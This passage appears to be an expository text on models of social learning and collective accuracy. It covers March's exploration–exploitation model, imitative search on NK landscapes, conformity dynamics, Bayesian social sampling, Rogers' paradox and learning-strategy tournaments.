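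A critic can object that a strategy may make a community more accurate without giving the estimate its current evidence supports. Suppose two geologists with the same data estimate the probability of an earthquake at 0.6 and 0.8. Even if communities that split the difference are more accurate after fifty rounds, it doesn't follow that these data support 0.7. Nor does a deadline make either original estimate better supported. The models' results are more relevant to colleagues who keep measuring the same quantity and comparing notes, as the agents do, than to two people who disagree once and receive no further evidence.

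## Copying the more successful and settling too early

Agents who average with their peers do not need to know which peers are doing best. If agents can see who is more successful, they can copy those agents and ignore the rest. Copying then works as selection and can make a population more accurate than it would be if its members each checked for themselves.

Under neutral copying, accuracy a settles at the success rate of the agents' own checks. When agents copy the more successful, selection also adds s·a(1 − a) to accuracy at each step, where s is the advantage of the right answer over a wrong one. Suppose again that 5% of the agents check at each step and that 80% of checks succeed. With s = 0.2, accuracy settles at about 96% instead of 80%. Even if only 30% of checks succeed, it settles at about 84%, because right answers spread once agents find them, while wrong ones die out. These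 gains depend on whether right answers get a better score, the measure of success that agents can see. If wrong answers look better to the same degree (s = −0.2), accuracy settles at about 19% even when 80% of checks succeed.

Even random mutation is useful when agents copy only those with more correct answers. Suppose the ten agents with five yes-or-no questions have all copied their best member and hold 01111. One agent now flips a random bit. The flip has a one-in-five chance of correcting the first answer, in which case copying spreads 11111 to everyone. Otherwise it spoils a correct answer, and nobody copies the result.

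*Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm* (Gonzalez-Hernandez, Marino and colleagues, 2023) simulates a forecasting contest in which blind mutation plays the same role. Twenty experts predict the answers to yes-or-no questions. Each has a degree of belief in a theory, from −4 (strongest disbelief) to +4 (strongest belief). The theory is true, so believing it improves an expert's forecasts. On average, experts at +4 give the actual outcome a probability of about 95%, undecided experts 50%, and experts at −4 about 5%.

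After each question, the experts earn points for accuracy relative to the group. The points are worth more when forecasts differed widely in accuracy and when the experts agree on what the outcome was. Experts who have fallen well behind tend to move one step toward the belief of the top scorer. Each expert's belief also randomly moves up one step with probability μ and down one step with the same probability.

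When all twenty experts started at −4 and μ was zero, they stayed there, because copying could not take them beyond the best belief already in the group. With μ = 0.01, the same starting group came to believe the theory, but only after many questions. Mutations are blind, but every step from −4 toward +4 improves an expert's forecasts, so experts who happen to step upward tend to earn more points and the others copy them.

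This works only if the points reflect what actually happened. The experts decide by majority what each outcome was, and biased experts deny outcomes that surprise them. When nineteen experts started at −4 and one at +4, the group was unlikely ever to change its mind if the bias parameter exceeded about 0.85. The model's formulas suggest that this is because, above a bias of roughly 0.83, more than half of a group of strong disbelievers deny an outcome that contradicts them. The majority then usually gets the outcome wrong, and the experts with the false belief collect the points.

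### March's model of an organisation

In the basic version of the model in March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991), knowledge grows without mutation and without anyone observing reality. Reality is a list of 30 dimensions, each with the value 1 or −1. An organisation has 50 members, each of whom holds a belief of 1, −1 or 0 (no opinion) on every dimension. It also has a code, which represents its shared rules, norms and procedures and contains one of the same three values for each dimension. The members' first beliefs are random, so on average they are right about a third of the dimensions, wrong about a third and undecided about the rest. The code starts at 0 on every dimension.

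Two things happen in each period:

1. Members copy the code. Wherever the code contains a 1 or −1 that differs from a member's belief, the member adopts it with probability p1.
2. The code changes toward the beliefs of the members who are right on more dimensions than it is. If the majority of these superior members disagree with the code on a dimension, the code stays as it is with probability (1 − p2)^k. Here k is the number of superior members who differ from the code on that dimension minus the number who agree with it.

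Suppose five members beat the code, which contains −1 on some dimension. Four of them believe 1 and the other believes −1, so k = 4 − 1 = 3. With p2 = 0.5, the code keeps its −1 with probability 0.5³ = 12.5% and changes to 1 with probability 87.5%. If only three of the five believed 1, k would be 1 and the code would change with probability 50%.

March ran 80 simulations for each setting. The members and the code always came to agree completely, though not necessarily on the truth. Their final beliefs were by far the most accurate when members copied the code slowly (low p1) and the code changed quickly (high p2). When members copied quickly, the final beliefs were more accurate if the code changed slowly.

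In *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which extends March's model, Rodan (2005) argues that without random changes an organisation can never know more than its best-informed founding member, which is true when everyone copies the best member's whole string. March's code instead follows a majority on each dimension separately, and that majority can be more accurate than any member, as it was for the ten agents and their five questions. In Rodan's own results, organisations without turnover facing an unchanging reality reached 0.7 to 0.82 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is complete knowledge, while the best of 50 random founding members would score about 0.33.

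### Why fast copying ends with less knowledge

March's explanation for the advantage of slow copying can be laid out in four premises:

1. The code can improve only by taking over a belief that differs from its own.
2. Whenever a member copies the code, one of these differences disappears, whichever side was right.
3. Nobody observes reality, so a correct belief that is in neither the code nor any member's head is lost for good.
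4. The faster members copy, the more correct beliefs disappear in this way before the code has taken them over.

Fast copying therefore produces agreement sooner, but with less knowledge. Jo (2024), in *Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning*, turns this argument into a formula by reducing reality to a single question. Suppose that the code is wrong and one member is right. In each period, the code adopts the member's belief with probability q, and the member adopts the code's belief with probability p. (This q corresponds to March's p2, and p to his p1.) If the code changes, the truth has won, because the code never abandons a correct belief. If only the member changes, the truth is lost. If neither changes, the same situation recurs in the next period. The probability that the truth wins is therefore

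q / (p + q − pq)

| | Member copies slowly (p = 0.1) | p = 0.5 | Member copies fast (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code changes slowly (q = 0.1) | 53% | 18% | 11% |
| q = 0.5 | 91% | 67% | 53% |
| Code changes fast (q = 0.9) | 99% | 95% | 91% |

Fast copying does harm while the code is wrong, because the people who could have corrected it adopt its errors instead. Once the code is right, fast copying only brings everyone to the truth sooner.

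In Jo's formula, a faster-changing code is always better, whereas March found the opposite when members copied quickly. The difference probably comes from the number of questions. A member who beats the code on a single question must be right about it, but members who beat it across thirty questions still hold many false beliefs. These can enter a fast-changing code and spread to other members before anyone corrects them.

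Jo's calculation also provides an independent check. *Replicating agent-based models* (Chanda and Miller, 2019) reports disparities between March's published description and the program that produced his results. Rodan reproduced those results but had March's program to work from. Jo's model does not depend on that program and still shows that slow copying preserves more knowledge.

March also found that, for any average copying rate, a mixture of fast members (p1 = 0.9) and slow ones (p1 = 0.1) ended with more knowledge than members who all copied at the average rate. Jo's one-question model shows why. Suppose two members are right, the code is wrong and q = 0.5. If both copy with probability 0.5, the group settles on the truth 76% of the time. If one copies with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, it does so 91% of the time, because the slow member usually keeps the right answer long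 enough for the code to change.

After 20 periods, the fast members in March's mixed organisations knew more than the slow ones, although the slow ones had contributed more to the code. The code is more accurate than the average member, so copying it usually helps the member who does it. March points out that members who can choose their own learning rate have no obvious reason to learn slowly.

### Bringing lost beliefs back

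The argument against fast copying is weaker if lost beliefs can return. March let members leave at random and replaced them with newcomers who held random beliefs. When members copied quickly, moderate turnover made the code more accurate after 20 periods, but turnover made it less accurate when they copied slowly. The newcomers knew less on average than the members they replaced, but they sometimes held a correct belief that everyone else had given up.

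Turnover acts here as blind mutation, and a little of it can be enough to correct the code. In Jo's model with one member, p = q = 0.5, and a code that starts out wrong, the code ends up correct 67% of the time without turnover if the member starts out right, and never if the member starts out wrong. If the member has a 1% chance of being replaced in each period, the code always becomes correct eventually, and the member is right 99% of the time in the long run. Correcting the code takes about 300 periods on average if both start out wrong. With a 50% chance of replacement, the member is right only 67% of the time, because so many newcomers have not yet learned from the code.

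In Rodan's 200-period simulations, turnover of around 1% per period gave the highest average knowledge when reality stayed the same. Rodan also let members experiment by replacing a belief with a random one. Moderate experimentation was valuable if members could do it on any question, but it helped little if they could do it only where the code had no position, or only where they had no opinion themselves. Such restrictions stop experiments from replacing correct beliefs, but also from replacing any false belief that everyone already shares.

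### Knowing who is more accurate

One objection is that March gives the organisation the knowledge it is supposed to acquire. The code changes toward members who are right more often than it is, so something in the organisation must be able to identify those members. Since nobody observes reality, it affects beliefs only through this selection.

Rodan's simulations confirm that learning depends heavily on how members are ranked. In one set, the organisation sometimes chose who could influence the code by length of service instead of accuracy. When reality did not change, knowledge declined only slightly as the share of such choices grew, because long-serving members had usually learned more. But when the organisation used only length of service, it learned nothing.

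So the objection is correct about where the knowledge comes from, but it doesn't undermine March's main result. The ranking shows which members are right more often, but not which of their beliefs are right, and Rodan's results suggest that it need not be used every time. Fast and slow copiers have access to the same ranking, so it cannot by itself explain why the slow ones end up knowing more.

A more serious limitation is that every correct belief in March's model raises a member's score by the same amount, so whoever has the higher score is closer to the truth. In many real problems, the value of one choice depends on the others, and someone with a higher score can be farther from the truth.

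### Local optima

Let the truth be 111, and let an agent's score depend on how many of its three bits are correct:

| Correct bits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

An agent with 110 has a score of 0.5 and is one flip away from the truth, 111. If it copies an agent with 000, its score rises to 0.6, but it loses both of its correct bits. It also can no longer reach the truth through flips that each raise its score, because flipping any one bit of 000 lowers the score to 0.4. The string 000 is a local optimum, meaning that no single flip improves it although a better string exists. If mutation flips each bit independently with a probability of 1%, an agent with 110 becomes 111 about once in a hundred attempts, and an agent with 000 does so once in a million.

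The order in which agents copy and search can decide the outcome. Suppose five agents start with random strings. If they all copy the best one and then try to improve it by single flips, they get stuck at 000 about 28% of the time. This happens whenever somebody starts with 000 and nobody with 111. If each agent first improves its own string, making the first helpful flip it finds, it has a 75% chance of reaching 111. At least one of the five then reaches 111 in 99.9% of cases, and the others can copy it.

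A problem is rugged if it has many local optima. To vary ruggedness, researchers use the NK landscape, introduced by the biologist Stuart Kauffman. A belief state is a string of N bits. Each bit's contribution to the score depends on its own value and the values of K other bits. Every combination of those K + 1 bits is assigned a random contribution between 0 and 1. The string's score is the average of its N contributions, and the string with the highest score serves as the truth.

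When K = 0, each bit has a best value regardless of the rest, so there is only one optimum and single flips can always lead to it. When K is larger, a 1 in the third place may raise the score of one string and lower that of another, so copying a successful agent's bit can lower the copier's score. At the maximum, K = N − 1, flipping one bit changes every contribution, and the scores of neighbouring strings are unrelated.

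### Following the leader on a rugged problem

In *Imitative learning as a connector of collective brains*, Fontanari (2014) measured how much copying the best agent helps on a rugged puzzle. The agents must assign a different digit to each of ten letters so that DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT. Of the roughly 3.6 million possible assignments, only one is correct, 526485 + 197485 = 723970. An agent's score is the absolute difference between ROBERT and DONALD + GERALD, and smaller is better.

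The error is a poor guide to the number of correct letters. One of Fontanari's examples has five of the ten letters right but an error of 1,050,568. If DONALD is 176531, GERALD is 294531 and ROBERT is 470948, only two letters are right, but the error is just 114. An agent with the first assignment that copied from an agent with the second would move toward an assignment with a much lower error but fewer correct letters.

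At each turn, an agent copies with probability p and otherwise swaps the digits of two random letters, a blind mutation. To copy, it finds the agent with the smallest error among those it can see and adopts one digit on which they differ, even if this increases its own error. The search ends when any agent finds the solution, and Fontanari counts the total number of turns all agents have taken by then. This measures how quickly the best agent succeeds, not how accurate the group is on average.

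Agents who never copied needed about 4.1 million turns on average, whatever the size of the group. The best combination Fontanari found was seven agents who copied 60% of the time. They needed about 150,000 turns, nearly thirty times fewer. Larger groups could do far worse. Twenty agents who copied 60% of the time needed seven times as many turns as agents who never copied, though they needed only a twentieth as many when they copied half the time.

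Fontanari suspected that large groups spend too long following a bad leader, and tested this by recording how long the smallest error in the group stayed the same. With six agents who copied 60% of the time, the smallest error typically changed every three to five rounds, but with seventeen it could stay the same for hundreds or thousands of rounds. A larger group is more likely to contain an agent whose error is much smaller than everyone else's, and the others then end up with assignments close to that agent's, which is usually far from the solution.

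Reia, Amado and Fontanari (2018), in *Agent-based models of collective intelligence*, counted 101 local optima in this puzzle. They used a slightly different rule, under which an agent identical to the leader mutates instead of wasting its turn. Under this rule, the best group had five agents who copied 96% of the time, and it again reduced the work more than thirtyfold. Large groups still got trapped, because when several agents hold copies of the same local optimum, any agent that leaves it soon copies one of the others and returns. Limiting how many others each agent sees, or including some agents who rarely copy, can reduce this danger, but both worsen the best possible performance.

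In another model that Reia and colleagues review, agents share pieces of a solution by posting hints on a common board, without following a leader. A hint is a set of digits that makes one column of the sum add up, and only 6 of the 351 possible hints belong to the solution. With unlimited space on the board, the agents needed about a tenth as many turns as independent agents. Ten agents with room for only ten hints needed about a hundredth as many. An agent that adopts a hint has to rearrange its other digits, which usually destroys the hints it already had unless they are all correct. Correct hints therefore survive more often and become more common on a small board.

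### Ruggedness, group size and partial copying

The puzzle has a fixed difficulty, so it cannot show how the effect of copying depends on ruggedness. Fontanari (2015), in *Exploring NK Fitness Landscapes Using Imitative Learning*, ran the same kind of search on NK landscapes with 4,096 possible 12-bit strings.

On the smooth landscape (K = 0), copying always helped. Five agents who copied at every opportunity found the best string in a fiftieth of the turns that independent agents needed. Adding more agents reduced this advantage even here, because only twelve strings are one flip away from the leader's, and agents crowded around it repeat one another's work.

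With K = 2, the landscape had four local optima. The highest reached 98% of the best possible score but had three of its twelve bits wrong. When about ten agents copied almost all the time, they typically got stuck there until a sudden jump took them to the best string. With K = 4, the landscape had 52 local optima, and groups of more than twelve agents who copied 80% of the time never found the best string. Fontanari obtained similar results on four other landscapes with K = 4.

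Even on the most rugged landscape, a group of any size could do at least as well as independent agents if it copied at the right rate, which was lower for larger groups. March also found that copying can be too fast, but partly for a different reason. His organisation settles too early because correct beliefs disappear. Fontanari's agents keep mutating and could in principle recover any string, but copying pulls them back to the leader before they can get far enough away. On rugged problems, a group may also do better if the network of who can see whom spreads information more slowly.

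Fontanari's agents copy one bit at a time without checking whether it suits them. *From Individual to Social Imitation* (Almirall and Tucci, 2026) compares this kind of blind copying with a more careful kind, on NK landscapes of 32 to 96 bits. Its simulated industry has 100 firms, each of which can observe ten others. A firm first improves its own string by flipping single bits, and copies only when no flip helps. It then copies each bit of the best firm it can see with a fixed probability.

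When firms copied the whole string, the population moved toward a single solution, and the best string any firm found was worse than with partial copying. The best results came when firms copied each bit with a probability of 10% to 20%. Incomplete copying preserves some differences, although copying errors can also destroy knowledge a population already has.

In the more careful version, a firm tests several pieces of other firms' strings in its own string and adopts the best one only if its score does not fall. On the most rugged landscapes, this improved the best string found by 42% to 93% of what blind copying had gained over no copying. The immediate benefit was almost the same whether the pieces came from a catalogue of patterns that successful firms had in common or from a single successful firm. The catalogue became more useful as problems grew, because one firm can supply only a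 few different pieces.

The firms benefited even when they judged the pieces imperfectly. They kept about half of the benefit when their estimates had a correlation of 0.5 with the pieces' true effect on the score, and almost none when the estimates were unrelated to it.

An agent that tests a piece before adopting it avoids changes that lower its score, but it can still adopt one that raises its score and moves it further from the truth. In the three-bit example, an agent with 110 that tried 000 would adopt it because its score would rise from 0.5 to 0.6.

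## Copying the majority, copying the prestigious and leaving discovery to others

People often cannot see how successful other people are, but they can see which answers are common and whom others follow. Many copying rules use only this information. According to *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, researchers have since the 1980s documented at least 26 strategies for learning from others.

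Suppose seven people out of ten answer yes to a question and three answer no. Someone who copies by popularity adopts each answer with a probability equal to its share, which amounts to neutral copying, and so answers yes 70% of the time. A conformist adopts the majority answer with a probability greater than its share. If he asks three random people and gives the answer most of them gave, he answers yes 78% of the time. Someone who copies by prestige follows a person whom others already admire or imitate, and that person may be one of the three who answered no.

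### How conformity can hold back the truth

Let p be the share of agents who are right about a yes-or-no question. At each step, an agent either asks three random others and adopts their majority answer, with probability D, or copies one random agent. The share who are right then changes on average by

D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

This is the standard formula for conformity, which goes back to Boyd and Richerson (1985). Conformity increases the share of agents who are right when more than half already are, and decreases it when fewer are.

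Now add guided mutation. If a share μ of the agents who are wrong discover the truth at each step, the total change is

D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1) + μ(1 − p) = (1 − p)·[μ − D·p(1 − 2p)]

The term D·p(1 − 2p) measures how strongly conformity resists the truth. It is largest at p = ¼, where it equals D/8. If μ is greater than D/8, the share of agents who are right keeps growing from any starting point. If μ is smaller, growth stops at the lower of two values,

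p = ¼·[1 ± √(1 − 8μ/D)]

and only a population that starts above the higher value reaches the truth. The table gives both values for D = 0.2, where the critical rate of discovery is 2.5% per step.

| Wrong agents who discover the truth per step (μ) | Population stalls if it starts below | Share right in the stall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47% | 3% |
| 1% | 44% | 6% |
| 2% | 36% | 14% |
| 2.6% | never | none |

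At a discovery rate of μ = 2%, a population in which a third of the agents are right becomes less accurate, even though discoverers never make a mistake. Conformity returns discoverers to the majority view as fast as new ones appear. Without conformity, the same discovery rate would bring everyone to the truth.

Progress can still be very slow just above the critical rate. At μ = 2.6%, a population that starts with nobody right needs about 185 steps before half its members are right, compared with about 26 under neutral copying. The formula also leaves out chance. In a small population, a lucky run of discoveries can push the share of members who are right past the higher value, after which conformity spreads the truth. Such a run takes longer to occur in a larger population.

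When checks are fallible, conformity amplifies whatever they tend to find. Suppose again that 5% of all agents check at each step. If 80% of checks succeed, conformity with D = 0.2 raises long-run accuracy from 80% to about 96%. Copying by score had the same effect when the right answer had an equally strong advantage. But if only 30% of checks succeed, conformity lowers accuracy to about 7%, whereas copying by score brought it to about 84%. Conformity does worse here because it favours the majority's answer even when that answer is wrong, while a score can still favour the right one.

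Some models use a much stronger form of conformity. In *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning*, a conformist copies an agent only if more than half of the others share that agent's state. If everyone in a large population followed this rule, a true answer held by 45% would disappear in one round. People seem to conform less strictly. *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* (2024) found conformity in both tasks of an online experiment, but participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, and the estimates varied substantially between the tasks.

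### When agreement is evidence

A conformist may have good reason to trust a majority. Suppose two people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 60% of the time. Both are right 36% of the time and both are wrong 16% of the time, so when they agree, they are right 69% of the time. With ten possible answers and errors spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, they are right 95% of the time when they agree, because two people who are wrong rarely make the same mistake. But if the second person copied the first, the probability that their shared answer is right is still 60%.

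Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, asked whether agreement is also informative when nobody knows how competent the informants are. They simulated groups whose members differed in ability and made independent, unbiased estimates. Answers that agreed more closely were more accurate on average, whatever the size of the group and the distribution of ability. Agreement was also a sign of competence, but a less reliable one, because when people differ little in ability, those in the minority are mostly unlucky rather than less competent.

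In six experiments with 1,197 participants in the United Kingdom, people drew much the same conclusions. In the first, they saw three or ten estimates from players of an unknown game and tried to guess the right answer. They rated their confidence at 4.6 out of 7 when the estimates were close together and 3.2 when they were scattered. In another experiment, participants judged experts' predictions of stock prices. Close agreement raised the perceived accuracy of independent experts by 1.9 points, but by only 0.9 points when all the experts had invested in the stock and stood to gain if others believed the prediction. A shared incentive can make experts agree even when they are wrong, so participants were right to give such agreement less weight, though perhaps they should have given it even less.

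Participants were slightly more confident in estimates from players who had talked at length beforehand than in those from players who had worked separately. Pfänder and colleagues note that this may be reasonable, because groups that discuss a problem often do better than groups that don't. The extra confidence would be misplaced if the players had only copied one another. In the conformity model's population that stalled at 14%, for example, 86% of members agree on the wrong answer, and most of them got it from someone else.

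Errors that seem independent can also share a cause. Pfänder and colleagues mention the Christian theologians who calculated that the Earth was about six thousand years old. Anyone who thought these scholars had worked independently would have taken their broad agreement as strong evidence for that age.

### Following the people others follow

Prestige can grow without any difference in merit. Suppose two equally good teachers start with one follower each, and every newcomer chooses between them with probability proportional to their current followers. After many newcomers, the first teacher's share is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. Half the time, one teacher ends up with more than three quarters of the followers, only because of how the early newcomers happened to choose.

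If prestige is unrelated to accuracy, copying the prestigious leaves expected accuracy unchanged but makes the group depend on a few people's errors. For the 101 people whose majority was right 79% of the time, following one admired person instead of the majority improves accuracy only if that person is right more than 79% of the time. Someone who gained prestige by being accurate may meet this standard, in which case prestige works as a delayed score. But people can also keep their prestige after they become less accurate, or be copied on questions where they know no more than anyone else.

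### Popularity combined with a private check

Popularity works much better when people use it only to decide what to consider. Krafft, Shmueli and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian collective learning emerges from heuristic social learning*, describe a rule with two stages, which they call social sampling:

1. Pick an option to consider, with a probability equal to its current popularity.
2. Look at the option's latest result. Adopt the option with probability η if the result is good and 1 − η if it is bad. After a rejection, start again.

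Here η > 1/2 is the probability that the best option gives a good result. Suppose η = 0.6 and options A, B and C have shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. The latest result is bad for A and good for the other two. Multiplying each share by the chance of acceptance gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for A, 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for B and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for C. Dividing by their sum, 0.5, gives new shares of 40%, 36% and 24%.

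Bayes' rule uses exactly the same calculation. If the old shares are the prior probabilities that each option is the best, the new shares are the posterior probabilities. Each person has looked at only one result or a few, but the distribution of choices across the population reflects all the results so far. The population also keeps trying less popular options, each in proportion to the probability that it is the best. This matches Thompson sampling, a method for a single decision-maker to balance trying out options against choosing the one that looks best.

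The exact match with Bayes' rule requires an infinite population whose initial choices are evenly spread. There must be one best option, and every other option must give good and bad results equally often. Everyone who considers an option at a given time must see the same result, and the agents must use the right value of η. In a finite population, the best option can lose its last user after a run of bad results, and nobody would then consider it again. To prevent this in their simulations, Krafft and colleagues gave every option a small extra chance of being considered. This extra chance acts as a mutation.

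People also have to consider options in exact proportion to their popularity. In *Human collective intelligence as distributed Bayesian inference* (Krafft, Zheng and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the work, simulated agents chose what to consider according to popularity raised to a power γ. Groups did much worse when γ departed even slightly from 1. Current popularity already reflects all earlier results, so the distortion compounds. With γ = 1.1, a result from ten steps ago counts about 2.6 times as much as the latest one, and early luck can decide the outcome. With γ = 0.9, it counts about a third as much, and the population gradually loses earlier evidence. Values above 1 correspond to conformity, so even mild conformity can spoil the accumulation of evidence.

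Krafft and colleagues tested the rule on a year of data from 57,455 users of eToro, an online trading platform where users can automatically copy another user's trades. Traders gained followers after good results and lost them after bad ones, and both changes were larger for traders who were already popular, as the rule predicts. A statistical model that included this interaction between results and popularity explained 37% of the variation in new followers, compared with 27% for a model without it.

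The evidence that popularity tracked the Bayesian posterior is much weaker. The correlation between the two was 0.03 for all traders and 0.17 for those with at least one follower. Taking logarithms, which reduces the influence of extreme values, raised these figures to 0.06 and 0.43. The platform also let users sort traders by popularity, which may have encouraged the behaviour the model describes. The users' choices fitted a value of η of only 0.51, so they were hardly more likely to follow a trader after a good result than after a bad one. Krafft and colleagues found that this weak response made collective learning slower than it could have been.

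Controlled experiments avoid some of these problems. Hardy, Krafft and colleagues (2022), in *Overcoming Individual Limitations Through Distributed Computation*, recruited 600 people to classify imaginary gemstones and divided them into three separate populations, each with ten generations of twenty people. Participants saw four new test results for each possible classification. A test was positive 60% of the time if the classification was true and 30% if it was false. Participants also saw the choices of a random member of the previous generation, and could switch to another member as often as they liked.

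The popularity of a classification correlated with the evidence from all generations (0.6), but more strongly with the newest evidence (0.88). So knowledge accumulated, but people gave too much weight to what they had just seen. They asked for another person's choices in only 19% of trials, although some may have used the first set they saw.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people chose parts for a spaceship after seeing an earlier participant's design and which of its parts had failed. The correlation between popularity and total evidence ranged from 0.16, with five people per generation and little, weak evidence, to 0.65, with twenty people and plentiful, strong evidence. Social sampling predicted choices better than plain copying in four of the five conditions. Plain copying did better when the evidence was strongest, so Hardy and colleagues suggest that people may adapt how they copy to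 the situation. The experiments give good support to the claim that simple copying with a check can accumulate evidence, but less support to the exact rule.

### Rogers' paradox

In all these models, somebody has to check the evidence. Checking takes effort and copying often takes little, so people may prefer to let others check. In 1988, the anthropologist Alan Rogers used a simple model to argue that low-effort copying can spread through a population without making it any more successful on average.

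Let a share L of each generation learn individually and always find the truth. The rest copy a random member of the previous generation. Between generations, the truth changes with probability u, which makes all old answers wrong. A copier is then right only if the person copied was right and the truth has stayed the same, so average accuracy a satisfies

a = L + (1 − L)(1 − u)a

and therefore

a = L / (1 − (1 − L)(1 − u))

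| Share who learn individually (L) | Truth never changes (u = 0) | u = 10% | u = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 91% | 67% |
| 10% | 100% | 53% | 18% |
| 1% | 100% | 9% | 2% |

To illustrate the paradox, suppose a right answer has a payoff of 1, learning individually reduces the payoff by 0.2, and u is 10%. Individual learners always get 0.8. If everyone learns individually, the first copier gets 0.9 on average, so copying spreads. Copiers then increasingly copy outdated answers from other copiers, and their average payoff falls. Copying stops spreading when that average reaches 0.8, with 44% of the population still learning individually. The population's average payoff is then the same as if nobody had ever copied, but its average accuracy has fallen from 100% to 89%.

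*Model 18*, a tutorial that simulates the argument, uses individual learners who are right only half the time. With a 10% chance of change per generation and a learning cost of 0.2, copiers made up about 80% of the population, but average success was no higher than that of individual learners. When the cost fell to 0.1, the share of copiers dropped to about half.

### Free riding under a fixed truth

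The paradox depends on a changing world. If u = 0, the formula gives a = L/L = 1 for any L above zero. One individual learner per generation is enough, because correct answers never become outdated. When *Model 18* ran without environmental change, copiers took over almost completely and average success rose clearly above that of individual learners. If learners are fallible, the rise comes from avoiding the penalty for individual learning, and expected accuracy goes no higher than the learners' own success rate, as under neutral copying.

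Free riding causes two problems even when the truth is fixed, and the first is delay. If a fraction L of each generation learns individually, the share of people who are wrong falls by that fraction each generation, so when L is 1%, it takes 69 generations to halve the error. More individual learning would benefit everyone who comes later, but the people who do it bear the whole burden.

The other problem is that learners may stop too soon. With a learning cost of 0.2, an individual does better by copying once more than 80% of the population are right. If everyone then stops learning, only neutral copying remains, and about one population in five ends in a false consensus. Learning would become worthwhile again as accuracy fell, but people would have to notice the fall, and they would see no sign of it if everyone agreed on a false answer.

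### Copying first and checking afterwards

Rogers' agents either always copy or always learn for themselves, whereas real people and animals can do both. In *Critical social learning*, Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) proposed a strategy in which individuals copy first and learn for themselves only if the result is unsatisfactory. They found that this strategy always does better than pure copying and typically does better than pure individual learning. It also resists invasion by the pure strategies unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment changes very often, or copying itself reduces fitness much more than individual learning does.

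The numbers from *Model 18* show how large the gain can be. Suppose critical learners always recognise a wrong answer, copy for free, and find the truth half the time when they learn individually. Their accuracy satisfies

a = (1 − u)a + ½·[1 − (1 − u)a]

With u = 10%, accuracy is 91%, compared with 33% for the mixture of copiers and individual learners in Rogers' model. If the truth is fixed, accuracy rises to 100%, since right answers stay in the population and every wrong answer gets another chance to be corrected. Free riding is also less of a problem, because the people who check are those whose own answer has just turned out wrong.

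This depends on being able to recognise failure. A bad fishing net catches few fish, but a wrong belief about the age of the Earth may never cause its holder any trouble. Suppose the truth is fixed and people misjudge a copied answer, right or wrong, with probability e. If individual learning succeeds with probability q, the odds that a critical learner is right settle at

a/(1 − a) = [q/(1 − q)]·[(1 − e)/e]

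With q = 0.5, accuracy settles at 1 − e, so a test that errs 10% of the time limits accuracy to 90%. If the test is no better than a coin toss, critical learners do no better than individual ones. The limit exists because someone who rejects a copied answer starts over. Under Krafft and colleagues' rule, a person who rejects one popular option considers another, and so still benefits from evidence others gathered.

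Mixed strategies also do well on harder problems. Barkoczi, Analytis and Wu (2016), in *Collective search on rugged landscapes*, simulated 100 agents on fifteen problems with many local optima. Agents who copied the best of three others, and searched alone only when none of the three had a better solution, did much better than agents who only copied or only searched. They did best when a fifth of their own searches were jumps to random solutions. In *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, a study of people solving complex tasks, the best performers also combined copying the leader with innovations of their own, while those who nearly always copied or nearly always innovated did relatively poorly.

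### The tournament of learning strategies

Researchers had studied only a small number of fairly simple strategies when Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, in *Why Copy Others?* (2010), offered a prize of €10,000 for the best one. Entrants submitted rules for agents in a simulated world with 100 possible behaviours. Most behaviours had a low payoff and a few had a high one, and payoffs could change over time. In each round, an agent made one of three moves:

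- Innovate: learn a random new behaviour and its exact payoff.
- Observe: learn a behaviour that another agent is using, with possible errors about the behaviour and its payoff.
- Exploit: use a known behaviour and collect its payoff.

Every move took one round, so copying took as long as individual learning. Each agent had a 1 in 50 chance of dying each round, and agents with higher average payoffs were more likely to leave offspring, who usually inherited their parent's strategy. The 104 entries first competed in pairs, and the best ten then competed all together under a range of conditions.

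The most successful entries relied almost entirely on copying, although most theory at the time predicted that a mixture of copying and individual learning would win. The winner, discountmachine, hardly ever innovated and gave older information less weight. Good strategies also spent little time learning, and did so mainly when payoffs had dropped, which suggested that the world had changed.

Rendell and colleagues argue that copying succeeded because agents tended to use the best behaviour they knew, so anyone who watched them saw behaviours that had already been chosen over others. If the tournament's payoffs are scaled so that a random behaviour has an average payoff of 1, the best of five random behaviours has an average payoff of about 2.3. Observing an agent who has tried five behaviours and uses the best therefore yields, on average, a behaviour with more than twice the payoff of one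 found by innovating. Copiers in Rogers' model get no such benefit, because the people they copy have only one answer and never compare it with another.

The tournament therefore shows that copying can be worthwhile even when it doesn't save effort, but it does not show that a population can do without discovery. The filter works only if people know several options and can see which is best. Where nobody can compare the payoffs of true and false beliefs, people demonstrate whatever they happen to believe, and copying is neutral again.

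### Who improves what everyone copies

*The refinement paradox and cumulative cultural evolution* (Miu, Rendell and colleagues, 2024) describes a second tournament, with 51 entries, which added a fourth move called Refine. An agent that played Refine spent the round improving a behaviour it already knew, and each further improvement brought a smaller gain. Other agents could then copy the improved version.

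Everyone was better off in a population whose behaviours had been refined, but refining did not generally benefit the agent who did it. The refiner gave up a round's payoff, while anyone who copied the result benefited without doing the work. Yet refinement reached its maximum in 60% of the simulations that allowed it. The four best entries all refined, but only under restricted conditions. Another entry refined only when its agents were old and so had little future payoff to lose.

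Once refinement was high, the best strategy was often to copy one behaviour at random and use it for life. Agents who did this fared badly in populations with little refinement, where most behaviours were poor, but they could take over a population of skilled refiners once the refiners had improved the behaviours. The winning entry, farsightpolymorph, stopped refining when it estimated that its population had reached this point.

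Blind copying was safe in these simulations because refinement always increased a behaviour's payoff. If an improvement could lead toward a local optimum, copying would spread it just as readily. Populations also converged on very few behaviours as refinement rose, leaving few alternatives. Miu and colleagues note that their model omits cooperation among innovators and the combination of existing behaviours, both of which may maintain variety in real societies. Real societies can also reward people who make improvements. Patents, for example, give inventors a share of the benefit by restricting the copying that would spread their inventions.

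## Copying errors, population size and the loss of knowledge

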